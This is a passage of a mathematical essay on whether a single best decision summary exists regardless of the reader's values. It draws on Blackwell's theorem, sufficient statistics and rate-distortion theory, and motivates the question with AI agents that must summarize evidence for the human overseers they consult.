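# Whether a best summary for a decision exists without presupposing the reader's values

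## What is a decision summary, and what would make one canonical?

A decision summary is a short account of the facts that one party gives another who has to choose what to do. A minister relies on one when reading a briefing instead of the full file, as does a patient when a surgeon explains a scan in two minutes. Since the middle of the twentieth century, statisticians and economists have studied what a piece of information is worth to a person who will act on it, and when one piece is worth more than another. They describe the information using terms such as "experiment", "signal" and "information structure".

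The same problem arises when an AI agent, a program that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, consults a person, the overseer, before an important step. The agent may have read thousands of pages and run hundreds of tests, and the overseer may have ten minutes, so the agent must summarize what it knows. The amount to summarize is probably growing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions between people and agents, found that the company's programming agent, Claude Code, now works on its own for longer. The agent's designer would like to know whether one summary is right whatever the overseer values, or whether the agent must first learn those values.

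Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that asks a mentor when it is unsure. The agent holds many models of the world and revises their probabilities as it observes more. To plan, it considers the most probable models that together make up a fixed share of its belief, say 95%, and picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. It also holds a set of models of the mentor, who may be a human or a program already known to be safe. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the expected reward if that mentor acted in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case figure by more than a random positive margin, or if the worst-case figure is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the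 probability of asking falls to zero over time and that the agent's performance comes to at least match the mentor's. They also prove that, for any event in a broad class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The proofs assume that the mentor chooses actions based on the entire history of the interaction, so the mentor has all the information the agent has and does not rely on a summary.

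Later work on agents that ask for help makes a similar assumption. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the design so that the agent yields to a mentor whenever its predicted value drops below a threshold, and the mentors again act on the full history. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the mentor shows the agent which action they would take in the current state. This simplification is reasonable for theorems about learning, but a human mentor who inherits a year of logs will not read them all, and what the mentor reads instead can affect their decisions.

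There is some direct evidence of that from finance. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) compared the judgements that decision models reached from company documents with those they reached from machine-written summaries of the same documents. When the models reread the original, they changed their answer for 7.0% of management reports and 5.7% of earnings calls. When they read a summary instead, the rate was more than twice as high for all four summarising models, on both kinds of document. Compression therefore changed decisions much more often than rereading did, although the readers were models and a changed answer is not always a worse one.

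### States, messages and value

A *state* is one complete way the facts relevant to a decision could be. The *reader* receives the summary and then chooses an *action* from the available options. An overseer is a reader whom an AI agent consults before acting. In the simplest model, the agent knows which state is the actual one and the reader does not. Before receiving the summary, the reader assigns each state a *prior probability*. A *utility function* represents the reader's values by assigning each pair of state and action a number that measures how good that action is for the reader in that state. Two readers can agree on every fact and probability and still have different utility functions.

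A *summary* is a rule that assigns a message to each state, possibly at random. The term refers to the whole rule because what a reader should infer from a message such as "no" depends on which states would have produced it. A summary without randomness is a *partition*, which divides the states into groups that share a message. Relabelling the messages doesn't change a summary's value, and *Natural Abstraction*, a 2023 post by paulom on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, counts two summaries as the same if they differ only in their labels. The post also observes that for any one utility function and any randomised summary, some partition with no more messages does at least as well. A writer with a single known reader can therefore ignore randomised summaries.

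The *message budget* is the number of different messages, or of bits, that the reader can take in. One bit allows two messages and two bits allow four. If the budget allows a separate message for every state, the agent can report the state, and nobody has to decide what to omit. With a smaller budget, the summary has to merge some states. It is *lossy* if it merges states that some reader would want to distinguish.

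The *value of a summary* is the expected utility of a reader who sees the message and then acts as well as possible. Write $p(s)$ for the prior probability of state $s$, $\sigma(m \mid s)$ for the probability that summary $\sigma$ sends message $m$ in that state, and $u(s,a)$ for the utility of action $a$ there. Then

$$V_u(\sigma) = \sum_{m} \max_{a} \sum_{s} p(s)\,\sigma(m \mid s)\,u(s,a).$$

For a given message and action, the inner sum adds up the action's utility over the states, weighting each state by the probability that it is the actual one and produces that message. The maximum picks the reader's best action for the message, and the outer sum adds the results over all messages. *Natural Abstraction* defines this quantity as the expected utility of a reader who follows the best policy, where a policy is a rule for turning messages into actions. QuantEcon's lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem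 on Comparing Experiments* notes that the reader can reach the maximum without randomizing, by making a definite choice for each message.

*Regret* is the value of the full facts minus $V_u(\sigma)$, which is what the reader loses by having only the summary.

The formula assumes an ideal reader, who knows the rule used to produce the message, trusts the agent to have followed it, updates correctly on the message and then makes no mistake. Real overseers will fall short in all these ways. The idealisation is still useful because any loss that remains with such a reader comes from what the summary left out.

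### The dam

Suppose an agent has studied a proposed dam, and the reader must approve or reject it. The dam may or may not be within budget, and it may or may not spare a habitat. The two facts are independent and each has even odds, so each of the four states has probability 1/4. Reader A cares only about the budget, Reader B cares only about the habitat, and Reader C wants the dam only if it is within budget and spares the habitat. Rejecting the dam gives each reader a utility of 0, and approving it gives them the following utilities.

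| State | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within budget, habitat spared | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Within budget, habitat lost | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Over budget, habitat spared | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Over budget, habitat lost | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With no information, approval has an expected utility of 0 for A and B and −0.5 for C, so none of them can do better than 0. With the full facts, A and B each approve in two of the four states and gain 1 in each, for an expected utility of 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. C approves in only one state and gets 0.25.

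Now suppose the summary is limited to one bit. One such summary, called Cost, indicates whether the dam is within budget. Reader A approves the dam if it is within budget, which happens half the time, so Cost is worth 0.5 to A. It is worth 0 to B, because the odds for the habitat are still even. Reader C rejects the dam if it is over budget. If it is within budget, there is still an even chance that the habitat is lost, so approval is worth 0 on average, the same as rejection. Cost is therefore worth 0 to C as well. Another summary, called Habitat, is worth 0 to A, 0.5 to B and 0 to C.

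The both-good summary is "yes" if the dam is within budget and spares the habitat, and "no" otherwise. All three readers approve on "yes", which has probability 1/4, and gain 1. After "no", three states remain. Only one is within budget and only one spares the habitat, so approval is worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 to both A and B, and they reject. C also rejects, because the one state C wanted is gone. The summary's value is 0.25 for each reader. When the dam is within budget but the habitat is lost, A would want to approve but rejects after hearing only "no".

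A reader of Match learns only whether the two facts agree, meaning that both are good or both are bad. After either message, the dam still has an even chance of being within budget and the habitat still has an even chance of surviving, so the odds that matter to A and B haven't changed. Reader C rejects if the facts differ. If they agree, C faces even odds between the one good state and the worst one, so approval is again worth 0. None of these readers gains anything from the message, even though it is true and rules out half of the states.

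| Summary | Value to A | Value to B | Value to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Habitat | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both-good | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full facts (two bits) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

There are seven ways to divide four states into two groups. The three missing from the table each separate one of the other states from the rest, such as the one where the dam is over budget and the habitat is lost. Each is worth 0.25 to A, 0.25 to B and 0 to C, so none improves on Both-good for A, B or C.

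Every reader in the table has a one-bit summary that leaves no regret: Cost for A, Habitat for B and Both-good for C. One bit is enough because there are only two actions. As *Natural Abstraction* points out, the problem becomes trivial once there are at least as many messages as actions, because a message can then stand for the best action. Telling A "Within budget", for example, amounts to advising A to approve. But the problem is trivial only if the writer knows which reader the summary is for.

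### Three meanings of "canonical"

A summary is canonical if the facts and the message budget determine it, without appeal to a particular reader's values. People who hope for such a summary may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The most demanding standard is that a summary be *best for every reader*, meaning that no other summary within the budget has a higher value under any utility function. QuantEcon's lecture uses the same test to compare sources of information. One source is at least as informative as another if every decision maker can attain at least as much expected utility with it. Blackwell's theorem, from the early 1950s, gives the exact condition for this. In the dam example, no one-bit summary passes the test, even with only two readers. To give A the full 0.5, the bit must settle whether the dam is within budget, which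 leaves no room for information about the habitat, so B gets 0. Randomising the messages does not help, because any randomness that added information about the habitat would make the information about the budget less reliable.

A weaker demand is that the summary be chosen by *a rule that mentions no reader*. The rule might refer only to the states, their probabilities and the budget. Such a rule could be definite and still select a useless summary. Suppose the rule is to divide the states into two equally likely groups. Cost, Habitat and Match all satisfy it, so it needs a tie-breaker, and one that doesn't mention readers might select Match. A rule may also refer to a reader implicitly. "Say whether all the facts are good" sounds neutral and yields Both-good, but somebody had to decide that staying within budget and sparing the habitat are the good outcomes. So the rule must be free of values,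 and the summary it selects must be of some use to its readers.

The last meaning is *good enough for every reader in a stated class*, where someone names the possible readers and sets a ceiling on regret. If the class is A, B and C and the ceiling is 0.25, Both-good qualifies because A and B each lose 0.25 compared with having the full facts, and C loses nothing. Cost does not qualify because it leaves B with a regret of 0.5. This standard is the most attainable of the three, and it may be all that a public body or an agent with many users needs. It still depends on values, because someone has to decide who belongs to the class, how much regret is tolerable, and how to compare one reader's utility with another's. If B's stakes were ten times as large, B would lose 2.5 under Both-good, and the same ceiling would exclude it.

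Whether any of these is possible matters a great deal for an agent that consults an overseer, because the arrangement can be criticized as circular. To write the best summary, the agent must already know what the overseer values, since those values determine which facts to keep. But an agent that knows the facts and the overseer's values can work out what the overseer would decide, so it has no reason to ask.

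## When is one summary at least as good for every reader?

A summary that is best for every reader must be at least as good as each alternative for every reader, so we can start by comparing two summaries. Readers with different values will usually disagree about which is better. The only case in which they cannot disagree is when someone with one summary could produce the other from it.

### Garbling

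Suppose the agent isn't sure whether the dam is within budget. Its summary, called Estimate, has three possible messages: "probably within", "unclear" and "probably over". An assistant shortens Estimate for an overseer who can take in only two messages. Without looking at the accounts, the assistant passes on "probably within" and "probably over" unchanged, and tosses a coin to choose between them when the message is "unclear".

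The shortened version is a *garbling* of Estimate, meaning a summary that someone can produce from another by processing its messages, without looking at the state again. In symbols, $\tau$ is a garbling of $\sigma$ if there are probabilities $g(m' \mid m)$, which do not depend on the state, such that

$$\tau(m' \mid s) = \sum_m g(m' \mid m)\,\sigma(m \mid s) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } m'.$$

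This is matrix multiplication. QuantEcon's lecture has a small example whose numbers suit the assistant:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.5 & 0.5\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.75 & 0.25\\ 0.25 & 0.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

The left-hand matrix is Estimate. Its top row gives the probabilities of the three messages when the dam is within budget, and its bottom row gives them when it is over budget. The middle matrix is the assistant's rule, with one row for each message received. The product is the shortened version. For example, when the dam is within budget, the overseer reads "probably within" with probability 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75.

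Nobody can recover Estimate from the shortened version. With even prior odds, a reader of Estimate who sees "probably within" puts the probability that the dam is within budget at 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. A reader of the shortened version never goes above 0.75. Further processing of the shortened messages can only average 0.75 and 0.25, so it can't produce a probability of 0.86.

Reader A, who cares only about the budget, gets 0.25 from either summary, so A loses nothing from the coin toss. A more cautious reader, who loses 3 instead of 1 by approving a dam that is over budget, gets 0.15 from Estimate and 0 from the shortened version. Some readers lose from a garbling and others are indifferent, but none can gain.

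### Blackwell's theorem

By Blackwell's theorem, $\sigma$ is at least as good as $\tau$ for every reader only if $\tau$ is a garbling of $\sigma$. More precisely, for a finite set of states, $\tau$ is a garbling of $\sigma$ if and only if $V_u(\sigma) \ge V_u(\tau)$ for every finite set of actions and every utility function $u$. The *Blackwell order* places $\sigma$ above $\tau$ when this holds.

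Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that if one experiment is a garbling of another, no decision maker can do better with the garbled experiment than with the original. He proved the converse only for two states, and wrote that nobody knew whether it held in general. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof and removed that restriction.

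One direction of the proof works by imitation. Suppose $\tau$ is a garbling of $\sigma$, and a reader has a good policy for $\tau$. If the reader gets $\sigma$ instead, they can apply $g$ to the message, which yields a message with the same probabilities in each state as under $\tau$, and then follow the old policy. The reader does as well as before, and may do better by using $\sigma$ directly.

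The other direction is harder to prove, because it requires finding a reader for whom $\tau$ is better than $\sigma$ whenever $\tau$ is not a garbling of $\sigma$. The proof constructs that reader's utility function as follows.

1. Treat a summary that uses $\tau$'s messages as a list of numbers, one for each pair of state and message. Each such summary is then a point in a space with that many dimensions.
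2. Let $G$ be the set of all garblings of $\sigma$ that use $\tau$'s messages. $G$ is convex, because choosing at random between two garblings of $\sigma$ gives another garbling of $\sigma$. It is also closed and bounded. The single point $\tau$ is a convex set too, and it lies outside $G$.
3. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat surface runs between them. In algebra, there are coefficients $c(s,m)$ such that, for every $\rho$ in $G$,

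$$\sum_{s,m} c(s,m)\,\tau(m \mid s) \;>\; \sum_{s,m} c(s,m)\,\rho(m \mid s).$$

4. Now turn the coefficients into values. Give the reader one action $a_m$ for each of $\tau$'s messages, and let $u(s,a_m) = c(s,m)/p(s)$. A reader who sees $\tau$ and responds to each message $m$ with $a_m$ has an expected utility equal to the left-hand side.
5. A reader who sees $\sigma$ must turn its messages into actions somehow. Since there is one action for each of $\tau$'s messages, any way of doing so is a garbling in $G$, and its expected utility is the right-hand side for some $\rho$. This reader therefore does worse with $\sigma$ than with $\tau$.

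*Natural Abstraction* gives essentially this argument, in terms of the outcomes that a reader can attain with each summary. The division by $p(s)$ in step 4 also explains why the prior drops out. Bertschinger and Rauh (2013) point out in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* that rescaling the utilities can undo any change in the prior, provided that every state has nonzero probability. A ranking in the Blackwell order therefore holds for two readers even if they disagree about the odds as well as about what is good.

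*Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) gives a different proof that makes the strength of the theorem easier to see. It uses a game in which one player chooses what the reader loses in each state after each of $\tau$'s messages, and the other chooses a way of garbling $\sigma$. Suppose that for every choice of losses, some garbling does at least as well as $\tau$, though possibly a different one for each reader. The game has an equilibrium, in which the second player has a single garbling that does at least as well as $\tau$ against every choice of losses. If this garbling sent some message more often than $\tau$ does in some state, the first player could attach a loss only to that message in that state, and the garbling would do worse than $\tau$. So the garbling sends no message more often than $\tau$ does in any state, and since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1,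 it equals $\tau$.

Neither proof requires the reader to be plausible. The coefficients of the hyperplane may describe someone with very odd preferences, and one such reader is enough to stop $\sigma$ from ranking above $\tau$. Sometimes, though, the reader who prevents the ranking is ordinary. Bertschinger and Rauh give an example that can be framed as a choice between three sites for the dam. One site lies on a geological fault. All three are equally likely to be that site, and the agent knows which one is. One summary, Name-or-Blank, names the site on the fault half of the time and is blank otherwise. Another, Clear-One, always names one of the two sound sites, chosen at random.

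A reader who must build somewhere, gaining 1 on a sound site and losing 5 on the faulty one, does better with Clear-One. This reader builds on the sound site it names and always gets 1. With Name-or-Blank, the reader gets 1 when the faulty site is named, but a blank leaves an expected utility of (1 + 1 − 5)/3 = −1, so the average is 0. (Bertschinger and Rauh put the average at −2, but their own table gives 0 when the odds are even, and the ranking is the same either way.) Name-or-Blank cannot imitate Clear-One, because a blank can occur wherever the fault is, so anyone who has to name a sound site after a blank will sometimes name the faulty one. But an engineer who gains 1 only by picking out the faulty site gets 2/3 on average from Name-or-Blank and 1/2 from Clear-One, so neither summary is at least as good as the other for every reader.

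Yet Name-or-Blank is at least as good as Clear-One for every reader who has only two actions. Bertschinger and Rauh prove this using the weaker comparisons that Blackwell introduced in 1953 for decisions with a limited number of actions. A designer who tested the two summaries only on overseers who approve or reject a plan would wrongly conclude that Name-or-Blank was at least as good for everyone, when it can be worse for an overseer with three options. This mistake can't happen when there are only two states, because the two-action comparison then coincides with the full Blackwell order.

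### Partitions and the dam

Partition A *refines* partition B if each group in A lies inside a single group in B. For summaries without randomness, *Natural Abstraction* notes that A stands above B in the Blackwell order exactly when A refines B. If A refines B, a reader can recover B from A by merging messages. If it doesn't, A puts together two states that B separates. A reader who gains 1 for correctly naming the group in B, and nothing otherwise, then always gains 1 with B but is sometimes wrong with A.

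If two different partitions have the same number of groups, neither ranks above the other, because a proper refinement must have more groups. Cost, Habitat, Both-good and Match each divide the dam's four states into two groups, so none of them ranks above another. The full facts rank above all four, and all four rank above a summary that has the same message in every state.

The values worked out for Readers A, B and C confirm this for most pairs. For instance, A prefers Cost to Both-good, while C prefers the reverse. Match was worth nothing to any of the three, but by Blackwell's theorem there must be readers who would object to ranking it last. Reader D, for example, is collecting cases for a study of dams that sacrifice either money or wildlife for the other. Including this dam gains D 1 if exactly one of the two facts is good and loses D 1 if not. Match is worth 0.5 to D, Both-good is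 worth 0.25, and Cost and Habitat are worth nothing.

The Blackwell order is therefore *partial*, meaning that it leaves many pairs of summaries unranked. One summary ranks above another only if it contains everything the other contains, so having more information in total is not enough. Other proposed orders rank more pairs. In *Blackwell without Priors* (2025), one experiment is robustly more informative than another if and only if the other is a linear transformation of it. A garbling is one kind of linear transformation, so this order keeps all of Blackwell's rankings and adds others. But Blackwell's order already includes every pair on which all expected-utility readers agree, so some of them must disagree with any ranking added to it.

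### When nothing relevant has to go

Most pairs of short summaries are unranked. But evidence often matters only for what it implies about the state, and then a summary that preserves all of those implications is at least as good as any other for every reader. Suppose the rock under a dam is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and an agent has drilled ten test holes. Each test passes with probability 0.9 if the rock is sound and 0.6 if it is not, independently of the others. There are 1,024 possible records of passes and failures, but the order of the results doesn't affect the probability that the rock is sound. If eight tests passed, for example, that probability is about 0.62 whichever two failed. The agent can therefore report only the number of passes, which takes eleven possible messages.

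A *sufficient statistic* is a summary of the evidence that leaves the reader with the same posterior probabilities, meaning the probabilities of the states after learning something, as the whole of the evidence would. The *minimal sufficient statistic* is the coarsest summary that does so. It merges two bodies of evidence $x$ and $x'$ exactly when

$$p(s \mid x) = p(s \mid x') \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

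No reader loses anything by using this summary, because the expected utility of an action depends on the evidence only through the posterior probabilities. Two bodies of evidence with the same posterior therefore call for the same choice, whatever the utility function. If the agent merged any further, some reader would be worse off. Nine passes put the probability of sound rock at about 0.91 and ten passes at about 0.98, and a reader who will build only above 0.95 needs to tell them apart. In 1951 Blackwell proved a general version, that any experiment is equivalent, for every set of actions, to a "standard experiment" whose outcome is a list of posterior probabilities.

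The readers don't have to share a prior either. Two records lead to the same posterior exactly when one record's probability is the same multiple of the other's in every state, and that condition does not involve the prior. A reader who starts with serious doubts about the rock can combine "eight out of ten" with those doubts and doesn't need the full record.

The minimal sufficient statistic is the nearest thing in this theory to a summary that is right for everybody. The evidence determines it once the states are fixed, but someone has to fix the states. An engineer who suspects that the drill was wearing out would want to know whether the failures came late in the day. If the state includes the drill's condition, the number of passes is no longer sufficient, and the summary must also include the order of the results. The summary can be independent of any particular reader's values only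 after someone has listed the facts a reader could care about. It may also be too long, since one bit cannot distinguish eleven messages.

A theorem from cybernetics, the study of control systems, also leads to the same summary. Conant and Ashby claimed in 1970 that a regulator, meaning anything that acts to control a system, must be a model of that system if it is as successful and as simple as possible. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that their proof establishes much less. The proof assumes that the regulator observes the system's state perfectly, and it counts the regulator as a model if its output is a definite function of that state, so even a device that copied its input would qualify.

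In Wentworth's repaired version, the regulator first observes some evidence and stores a message about it. It then receives further information that determines which decision problem it faces, and it acts on both this information and the message. The message must be as small as possible without making any decision worse. The possible problems must also be varied enough that whenever two bodies of evidence lead to different posteriors, at least one problem has a different best action under each posterior.

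If two bodies of evidence give the same posterior, the best action is the same in every problem, and the regulator saves space by storing the same message for both. If they give different posteriors, the regulator must tell them apart in at least one possible problem, so it must store different messages. The stored message therefore distinguishes bodies of evidence exactly when their posteriors differ, which makes it the minimal sufficient statistic. An agent that must write its summary before it learns the overseer's values is in the same position as the regulator, with those values as the information that arrives late. The result depends heavily on the richness condition, because an agent that could rule out most utility functions in advance could merge more of the evidence without loss.

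*Natural Abstraction* corrects Wentworth's conclusion that the message has to store the posterior itself. The message must preserve the division of the evidence into groups, and quite different systems can produce the same division. If a sound rock passed each test with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9, the agent would still report the number of passes, but eight passes would now mean a probability of about 0.71 instead of 0.62. The posterior is therefore stored in the combination of the message and the reader's knowledge of how reliable the tests are. A human overseer can receive a sufficient message and still choose badly because they don't know what it implies.

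*Natural Abstraction* also shows how to extend the Blackwell order to summaries of evidence. The extension compares summaries by how likely each message is in each state, and ignores any part of the evidence that has no bearing on the states. For example, "the first test passed" and "the second test passed" are different facts about the drilling record, and neither implies the other. But the two are equally likely if the rock is sound, and also equally likely if it is unsound, so they are equally good for every reader who cares only about the rock.

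### Combining two summaries

Suppose two offices each rely on their own summary, and the agent must replace both with a single one that leaves no reader worse off. The full facts would work, but they may contain far more than either office had. Ideally the agent would find the *least upper bound*, a summary that ranks above both originals and below every other summary that ranks above both. It would be canonical in the limited sense that it adds the least needed to leave no reader worse off. An order in which every pair has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound is a *lattice*.

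Two partitions always have a least upper bound, their common refinement, which puts two states together only if both partitions do. For Cost and Habitat, this is the full facts. Allowing random summaries does not produce a smaller upper bound. Each message of a summary above Cost must show whether the dam is within budget, since otherwise nobody could reproduce Cost from it without error. If the summary is also above Habitat, each message must show what happens to the habitat too.

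One summary is also at least as good for every reader in problems with two states, even when the summaries are random. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2026) gives an example in which a patient has either Covid or flu. A cough appears in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, and a fever in 50% of Covid cases and 10% of flu cases. The least informative summary that is at least as informative as either symptom alone has three messages, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 under Covid and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 under flu. Merging the first two messages gives the probabilities for a cough, and merging the last two gives those for a fever.

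Bertschinger and Rauh prove that the Blackwell order is not a lattice when there are three or more states. Their proof uses two summaries that can be applied to the three dam sites. Every message in either summary rules out one site and leaves odds of two to one between the other two. In the first summary, here called Clockwise, the odds favour site 1 over site 2, site 2 over site 3, and site 3 over site 1. In the second, Anticlockwise, they favour the other site in each pair.

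Suppose each of the three sites has an alarm that sounds with probability 5/6 if the fault is at that site and 1/3 if it is elsewhere. A person with Clockwise can reproduce any of these alarms. To reproduce the one for site 1, the person sounds the alarm whenever the message favours site 1, half the time when it favours site 3 over site 1, and never when it rules site 1 out. A person with Anticlockwise can also reproduce any of the alarms. Clockwise and Anticlockwise therefore both stand above all three alarms, so a least upper bound of the alarms would have to stand below both.

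No such summary exists, for a geometric reason. For a reader with two actions, "yes" and "no", each policy gives a probability of "yes" in each state, so with three states it is a point in a cube. The points a reader can reach with a given summary form a solid, and if one summary is below another, its solid fits inside the other's. The solid for the alarms' least upper bound would have to contain every point the alarms can reach and lie within the overlap of the solids for Clockwise and Anticlockwise. The alarms' points include all the corners of that overlap, so the solid would have to be the overlap itself. But the overlap has triangular faces, and every face of a summary's solid must look the same after a half-turn, which a triangle does not. This problem does not arise with two states, where the solids are flat polygons.

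The three alarms have no least upper bound, so some pair of summaries has none either. If every pair had one, combining two of the alarms and then combining the result with the third would give a least upper bound for all three.

An agent that reports facts it knows for certain can avoid this problem, because its summaries are partitions. An agent that reports test results often can't, because a result depends on the state only with some probability, so the summary is random from the reader's point of view. When two summaries have no least upper bound, any combined summary that protects both offices will give some reader more than another equally protective one would, and the facts do not determine which readers should get the extra information.

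## Why does the best short summary depend on what the reader wants?

For every partition, there is a reader for whom it is the only best summary with that number of groups. The Blackwell order therefore never ranks one partition above a different one of the same size. An agent that doesn't know what its reader wants also can't narrow the choice to a few similar partitions by ruling out those that are poor for everyone.

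### A reader for every partition

*Natural Abstraction* constructs this reader directly. Take any partition of the states into $k$ groups, $P_1, \dots, P_k$. Give the reader $k$ actions, one for each group, and let

$$u(s,a_i) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } P_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The reader gains 1 for naming the right group and nothing for naming a wrong one. With this partition as the summary, the reader is always right. To always be right with another summary of $k$ messages, the reader must use all $k$ actions, so each message must lead to a different action. A state in $P_i$ can then produce only the message that leads to $a_i$, so the other summary is the same partition with new labels. This also holds for random summaries, as long as every state has a positive probability.

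No summary is therefore best for every reader when the number of messages, $k$, is at least two but smaller than the number of states. There are then at least two different partitions of the states into $k$ groups, and a summary that was best for everyone would have to be identical to both. Giving the agent more information would not help, because the agent in this model already knows the state.

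The number of possible one-bit summaries grows very quickly with the number of facts. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 states, which can be divided into two groups in $2^{1023}-1$ ways, a number with 308 digits. Each division is the unique best one-bit summary for some possible reader.

In the dam example, even Match is the single best one-bit summary for Reader D, who studies dams that sacrifice either money or wildlife. It is as useful to D as the full facts. Readers with more ordinary aims also need different summaries, and the single best one-bit summary is Cost for A, Habitat for B and Both-good for C.

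Readers who care about the same fact can also need different summaries. In the earlier example, an agent drilled ten test holes to find out whether the rock under a dam is sound. One reader gains 1 by building on sound rock and loses 1 by building on unsound rock, and so builds if the probability of sound rock is above 0.5. A more cautious reader has the same gain but loses 19 by building on unsound rock, and so needs a probability above 0.95. The best one-bit summary for the first reader is whether at least eight tests passed. It is worthless to the cautious reader, because "at least eight" raises the probability of sound rock only to about 0.85. The cautious reader wants to know whether all ten tests passed, but that summary is worth only about 0.17 to the first reader, compared with 0.38 for the "at least eight" summary.

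### Compression with and without loss

Part of the engineering theory of compression makes no reference to anyone's values. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, described a source of messages by its probabilities alone and called the meaning of the messages "irrelevant to the engineering problem". His example of an efficient code was the telegraph, which uses a single dot for E, the most common letter in English, and longer sequences for rare letters such as Q and X.

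The same method works for states. Suppose the dam's four states had probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The agent could label them 0, 10, 110 and 111, and would then use 1.75 bits on average. No lossless code has a shorter average length, because 1.75 bits is the *entropy* of the state:

$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s).$$

The formula contains no utilities. Every reader can recover the state from the label, so the agent can use the same code for all of them.

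If the budget is too small for a lossless code, the agent also needs to know which errors matter. Shannon (1959), in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, therefore began with a table of numbers giving the cost, or *distortion*, of reproducing one letter as another. Rate-distortion theory, which grew out of this work, asks how few bits are needed to keep the expected distortion at or below a limit $D$. If $d(s,a)$ is the distortion when the state is $s$ and the receiver's output is $a$, the answer is

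$$R(D) = \min_{\sigma:\; E[d(s,a)]\le D} I(S;A), \qquad I(S;A)=\sum_{s,a}p(s)\,\sigma(a\mid s)\log_2\frac{\sigma(a\mid s)}{q(a)}.$$

Here $\sigma(a \mid s)$ is the probability of output $a$ in state $s$, and $q(a)$ is its overall probability. $I(S;A)$ is the *mutual information*, the average number of bits that the output reveals about the state. It is zero if the output has the same probabilities in every state. The minimum is over all rules $\sigma$ that respect the limit.

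Rate-distortion theory does not specify the distortion function. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, call this the theory's main problem, because the distortion function determines which features of the signal are relevant, so choosing it arbitrarily means choosing the relevant features arbitrarily. Their example is speech. A transcript needs far fewer bits than a recording and keeps all the words, but a listener who wanted to identify the speaker would need much of what it leaves out.

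For a decision, the natural distortion is the reader's regret. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, make this substitution in a study of how to learn a good action when there is too little time to find the best one. The receiver's output is now an action, and its distortion is how far it falls short of the best action in that state:

$$d(s,a)=\max_{a'}u(s,a')-u(s,a).$$

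They illustrate this with a military outpost that has sensor readings and intercepted messages, and a command centre that must issue orders. How much the outpost must send depends on how predictable its observations are and how much they affect the quality of the orders. A command centre with other objectives could therefore need a different report on the same observations.

Russo and Van Roy also note that $R(D)$ is never greater than the entropy of the best action, since the agent could always transmit that action. With the original even odds for the dam, this entropy is 1 bit for A and B. It is about 0.81 bits for C, who should approve in only one state out of four. Fewer bits are enough if the reader tolerates some loss. A wrong decision costs A exactly 1, so A's rate is

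$$R(D)=1+D\log_2 D+(1-D)\log_2(1-D)$$

for $D$ up to 0.5. It falls to about 0.53 bits when $D$ is 0.1 and 0.19 bits when $D$ is 0.25. Reader B has exactly the same curve, but B's bits have to be about the habitat and A's about the budget. Knowing how many bits a reader needs is therefore not enough to write the summary.

The formula for the best rule shows where the reader's values enter. For any distortion function, as Tishby and colleagues explain, the rule that achieves $R(D)$ has the form

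$$\sigma(a\mid s)=\frac{q(a)\,e^{-\beta d(s,a)}}{Z(s)},$$

where $\beta$ is larger when the limit on distortion is stricter, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rule makes an action less likely in a state where it would cause more regret. If every action causes the same regret in two states, the rule treats those states identically, however different they are in other respects. The habitat never affects A's regret, so A's rule ignores it. When $D$ is 0.25, A's rule recommends the right action with probability 3/4 and reveals nothing about the habitat.

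These fractions of a bit are averages that the agent can approach by encoding a long run of reports together. For a single decision, the overseer receives one of a whole number of possible messages. Even then, the reader's losses must be specified. In their textbook chapter on rate distortion, Cover and Thomas describe the task for a single sample. With $R$ bits, the representation can take $2^R$ values, and the designer must choose those values and the region of cases each one represents. For a decision, the regions are the groups of a partition and the values are actions.

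A message can be much shorter if the reader will accept an option slightly worse than the best. Suppose, in an example adapted from Russo and Van Roy, that an agent has assessed a million sites whose values to the reader are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Naming the best site takes about 20 bits. Naming the first site on the list that comes within 0.1 of the best takes about 4.7 bits on average, and this figure hardly changes if the list grows longer. But the agent must know what the reader values to shorten the message this way, because that determines which sites are within 0.1 of the best.

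### One reader, several budgets

*Natural Abstraction* shows that even an agent that knows the reader's utility function can do badly if it ranks the facts by importance and includes as many of the top ones as the budget allows. This method can fail because the best summary with four messages may have nothing in common with the best summary with three.

Its example can be told as a story about a burst pipe. A building has three floors and four wings, with one room on each floor of each wing, and the pipe is equally likely to be in any of the twelve rooms. The reader has time to close one valve. Closing the valve for the right floor is worth 4, the valve for the right wing 5, and any other valve nothing.

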